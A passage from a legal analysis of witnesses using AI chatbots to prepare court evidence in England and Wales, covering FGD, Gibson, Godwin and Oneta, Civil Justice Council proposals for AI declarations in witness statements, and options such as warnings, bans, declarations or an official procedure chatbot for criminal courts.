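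Still, the broad version is easy to remember, and it spares nervous witnesses from having to judge where procedure ends and evidence begins. It also guards against chatbots that offer more than the witness asked for. But it disadvantages witnesses who would have asked only about procedure and who have nobody else to ask late at night.

The judges named one sanction, saying that "in an extreme case" a court "may have to consider excluding evidence". They gave no example of an extreme case, but C's two documents apparently did not amount to one, since the judges expected that they could be dealt with in an ordinary trial.

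The sanction would also affect the prosecution more than the defence. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, the usual power to exclude unfair evidence, applies only to evidence that the prosecution relies on. A defence witness who had rehearsed with a chatbot would more likely face hostile questions about it and a sceptical jury. In a case like C's, excluding the only witness would end the prosecution, so a complainant has much more to lose than a defence witness from the same conduct.

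### Responses in criminal justice

The judges suggested that three bodies, none of which had to respond, "may wish to consider" how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings. These were the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces; the Crown Prosecution Service; and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes criminal courts' rules of procedure.

By October 2026, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, according to Thorne (2026) in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*. The pause does not stop a complainant from using a chatbot at home.

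It is less certain whether any of the three bodies has dealt with witnesses' own use of AI. Law firms' commentaries on *FGD* mention no response, but many were written before the autumn, so they are weak evidence that there has been none.

The timing suggests that *Gibson*, the case of the officer who used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement, influenced the police pause more than *FGD* did. The Court of Appeal decided *Gibson* on 22 September. The offender had already pleaded guilty to four offences, including inflicting grievous bodily harm, and received 44 months in prison. The officer used AI at the sentencing stage, when there was no jury and nobody would cross-examine the victim on the statement.

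Dolan and Hill report that the sentencing judge seems to have recognised how the statement was written and relied on only a few facts from it, which the victim had mentioned in interview, so the appeal failed on this point. But the appeal judges said that criminal courts should never rely on a statement written like this. The officer has since lost frontline duties and faces an investigation into this and other cases.

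That language is much stronger than "firmly discouraged". The difference is reasonable because an officer who writes a statement produces evidence in someone else's name and has an employer who can discipline them, while C was a member of the public preparing to answer questions.

Nobody knows how often undisclosed AI use affects court cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 such cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian legal newspaper Zakon i Biznes (2026). Judges had complained of AI-generated witness evidence and of precedents and laws that do not exist. In November a Crown Prosecution Service lawyer cited an invented case. The Ministry of Justice said it was acting to keep any use of AI in court safe and controlled.

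The Bureau worked from published judgments, so its count includes only uses of AI that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. A false citation is easy to check against a law library, but a witness who rehearsed with a chatbot and deleted the conversation would probably never appear in the count.

### Two civil cases

In *Godwin v Godwin*, decided in April 2026, two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. Neither had a lawyer. One brother and his former wife ran their witness statements through ChatGPT before the hearing at the High Court in Leeds. In the statements, they disclosed "limited assistance" from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and presentation.

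Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes Judge Klein's reasoning at length. Both witnesses claimed that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words, but the judge did not have their first drafts and so could not check. The judge also found "digital assistant" an odd phrase for someone to choose, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied it or that the brother was trying to obscure what he had done. The judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and so treated them with caution.

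The judge was rather harsh to see no good reason for using ChatGPT when a word processor can check spelling, since many people now proofread with a chatbot out of habit. The missing drafts were a better reason for caution. Without them, the judge had only the finished statements and could not see what had changed, much as the court in C's case had the suggested answers but not C's prompts.

An earlier order in *Godwin* had warned that the court might exclude statements that broke the rules or give them less weight. Judge Klein treated the statements with caution instead of excluding them. The appeal judges in *FGD* expected a jury to do much the same, although a jury, unlike a judge, does not give reasons for distrusting a witness.

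The claimant in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, a company dispute decided in March 2026, was coached through smart glasses while giving evidence. Legal Futures' *High Court: Witness coached via smart glasses while giving evidence* reports that he was testifying through an interpreter and paused noticeably before his answers. The opposing barrister heard interference coming from near him and asked whether he could take off his glasses. A few questions after he removed them, a voice came out of the phone in his jacket.

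The glasses had been relaying a telephone call. The claimant suggested that ChatGPT had caused the voice, but Judge Agnello said this explanation "lacks any credibility". She found that a person had been coaching him, though she did not need to decide who.

*Oneta* is therefore a case about human coaching, with technology only the means of delivering it. In the Lewes trial, C said that AI had written the documents, while the defence suspected a person. The judge in *Oneta* found that a witness had blamed AI to hide a person's involvement. That does not make C's explanation less likely, but it shows that the defence's suspicion was not fanciful.

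In *Oneta*, Judge Agnello heard the claimant's evidence and then rejected all of it. Bristows cite the case as an example of a court excluding evidence because of technological coaching, but excluded evidence plays no part in the decision. She rejected the evidence not only because of the coaching but also because the claimant had lied about the glasses and other people had prepared his witness statements. The case is therefore poor support for the idea that coaching alone would lead a criminal court to exclude a witness.

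Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted by Legal Futures, predicted that "next time it will be AI". A chatbot that displays text on a lens might cause no interference and make no sound. Courts can respond by taking devices from witnesses before they give evidence, but they have no similar way to stop witnesses from preparing with AI at home.

### Declarations in civil cases

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has done the most detailed work on AI and witness statements, but its scope was narrower than the appeal judges' reference to it might suggest. According to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, its working group had to consider whether rules should govern AI use "by legal representatives", a remit that did not cover witnesses who consult a chatbot on their own.

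Written statements matter more in civil trials because they normally replace the account that a witness in a criminal trial gives in person or on video. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that statements prepared for trial with a lawyer's help should carry a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate their content. Generating content would include altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. The report exempted transcription and spell checking.

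The law firm CMS reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Bar Council supported a declaration. The Bar Council pointed out that a tool for improving text may lead witnesses to conclusions they would not have reached themselves. The Law Society wanted guidance even before any rule change, and asked for a definition of "producing" a statement with AI.

The council was less sure by the summer, in an update that Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* dates to 30 June. Legal Futures reported that the working group now thought many of the concerns were not new, and asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might be enough. The appeal judges in *FGD* had relied on much the same safeguards a few weeks earlier.

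In the end the council kept the declaration. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that, under the final version, a witness of fact, who describes events rather than giving an expert opinion, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". Experts may use AI for the substance of their reports if they declare it in enough detail for the other side to test the work. The distinction makes sense because another expert can repeat an analysis to check it, which isn't possible with a witness's memory.

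The declaration would not rule out any particular tool (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026). The working group also decided against making lawyers name the tools they use (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). These are recommendations, and the committee that writes the civil rules would have to adopt them.

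The change in wording between February and October could matter in practice. The table applies both versions to invented examples. No court has interpreted either version, so the answers are analysis rather than settled law.

| What the witness does | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks AI to correct the spelling | Can sign | Can sign |
| Asks AI to make a sentence read better without changing the facts | Cannot sign, because this is rephrasing | Arguable, since the facts are the same but some of the words are not the witness's own |
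| Accepts a detail that AI suggested | Cannot sign | Cannot sign |
| Talks the events over with a chatbot, then writes the statement alone | Can probably sign | Probably cannot sign if the conversation affected the statement |
| Signs the statement, then rehearses cross-examination with a chatbot | Can sign | Can sign |

The fourth example is difficult because the witness may not know the answer. People in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often misremembered which ideas had come from AI, so an honest witness could sign a false declaration.

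C's situation resembles the last example, because C's main account came before the AI documents. In a civil case, a witness who did the same could truthfully sign either declaration. Simmons and Simmons warn that civil witnesses may use AI before trial on their own initiative, and the council's recommendation on witness statements would not cover them.

Since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in its Practice Note SC Gen 23, has forbidden the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to embellish, dilute or rephrase a witness's written evidence. Each statement must also confirm that nobody used AI to generate it. The English proposal of February 2026 listed nearly the same forbidden changes. The Australian rule also concerns written evidence, so it would not obviously have stopped C from practising answers at home.

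An absolute ban would also conflict with some existing English practice. CMS describe a trial in May 2026 in which Garfield AI, a law firm built around AI, won a freelancer's claim for unpaid fees. Garfield's system had prepared the witness statements, and a barrister presented the case. The solicitors' regulator has authorised Garfield to handle claims of up to £10,000, for which the rules on witness statements are looser.

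### Four options for criminal courts

Copying the civil declaration would not solve C's problem in criminal courts, because a complainant's main account is usually a police recording and the risky preparation happens after that recording is made. Other possible responses include warning witnesses, banning AI preparation, requiring witnesses to declare it, or offering an approved source of help with procedure.

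A warning would take the least effort, and it might well have worked with C, whose open answers about the documents suggest that C may not have known the preparation was improper. Police interviewed C years before the trial and may have had no reason to mention chatbots then. The police or prosecutors could instead give the warning when the court fixes a trial date, and repeat it shortly before the witness gives evidence.

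A simple warning such as "Don't use AI" may lead a witness who has already used it to panic and delete the conversation. That could make the trial less fair, because the defence would lose the prompts and the chance to test the answers against them. A better warning would tell witnesses not to put their account into a chatbot or ask it for likely questions and answers. It would add that anyone who has already done this should keep everything and tell the police.

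Nobody would normally know if a witness ignored the warning. But if the AI use came to light, a written record of the warning would strengthen the defence's cross-examination. The warning would also be fairer to witnesses, who at present may first hear of the rule when someone accuses them of breaking it.

A ban on witnesses' use of AI would add little in C's case, because the courts already forbid coaching. It would mainly extend the prohibition to harmless questions about procedure. It would also be hard to define. Search engines often place an AI-written answer above their other results, so a witness who looked up the court's opening hours might break the rule by accident.

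Enforcement is the larger difficulty. The Doughty Street Chambers article doubts that software or people can reliably detect AI use in a document without an admission, a clear audit trail or an obvious sign, and warns of long side disputes about whether it happened. Detection is harder still when the witness produces no document and only speaks in court. Detection at Lewes took a full download of C's phone, which the appeal judges thought troublingly broad. A court that found a breach would have to punish a complainant or exclude the evidence, and either could deter people from reporting rape.

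Bans are much better suited to professionals. A police force can control the software on its computers, keep logs of what officers type and discipline those who break the rules. It can also check whether officers comply with a ban on AI-written statements, which no one can do for a witness at home.

A duty to declare AI use would have helped more at Lewes. If a prosecutor had asked C some weeks before the trial, "Have you used AI to go over your evidence or practise answering questions?", C would probably have said yes, given how frank C was later, provided the preparation had already begun. The prosecution could then have asked for that one conversation and disclosed what was relevant. R's barrister could have planned the cross-examination around it, and the trial might have gone ahead without a full download or a stay. Asking again just before C gave evidence would have covered any later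 use.

Dolan and Hill suggest a simpler change for written evidence, adding a line about AI to the statement of truth. In the two versions they mention, witnesses would either confirm that the words are their own and not AI's, or disclose that they used AI, as the House of Lords now requires for written evidence to its committees. Neither version would have revealed C's preparation if C had signed it at the time of the police interview.

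A dishonest witness would answer no, and the court would learn the truth only by chance. Honest witnesses might also be worse off for admitting they had used AI. In *Godwin*, the judge turned to ChatGPT after the witnesses had disclosed using it, and a witness who had said nothing would probably have escaped criticism. A judge could reduce this unfairness by telling the jury that using a chatbot is not in itself a sign of lying.

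The question should also cover coaching by people. The coach in *Oneta* was a person, and a friend who writes out suggested answers can do as much harm as a chatbot. The wording "Has anyone, or any software, suggested how you should answer questions about this case?" would cover both without asking about the witness's other online activity.

The last option is for the Crown Prosecution Service or the Witness Service to offer witnesses an official chatbot that explains court procedure and declines to discuss evidence. At any hour, it could tell someone in C's position that they may ask for a break or say they do not remember. If a user started to describe the night in question, it could stop them and explain why, as *Momodou* requires of human trainers.

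An official service would meet only part of C's apparent need. The documents dealt with what the writer called "the heart of the case", which the service would have to refuse to discuss. A frightened witness could then turn to an ordinary chatbot, and the official service would have no record of it. Anything a witness typed to the official service about the offence might also have to go to the defence. The service would need to make this clear before the first question, which could put some people off using it.

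Even so, witnesses would find a warning easier to follow if it also directed them to an official source of help. The police and prosecutors could probably introduce both through guidance, along with a question about outside help before cross-examination. A penalty for witnesses would need a much clearer rule than the judges' advice in *FGD*, and a way to tell when a witness had broken it.
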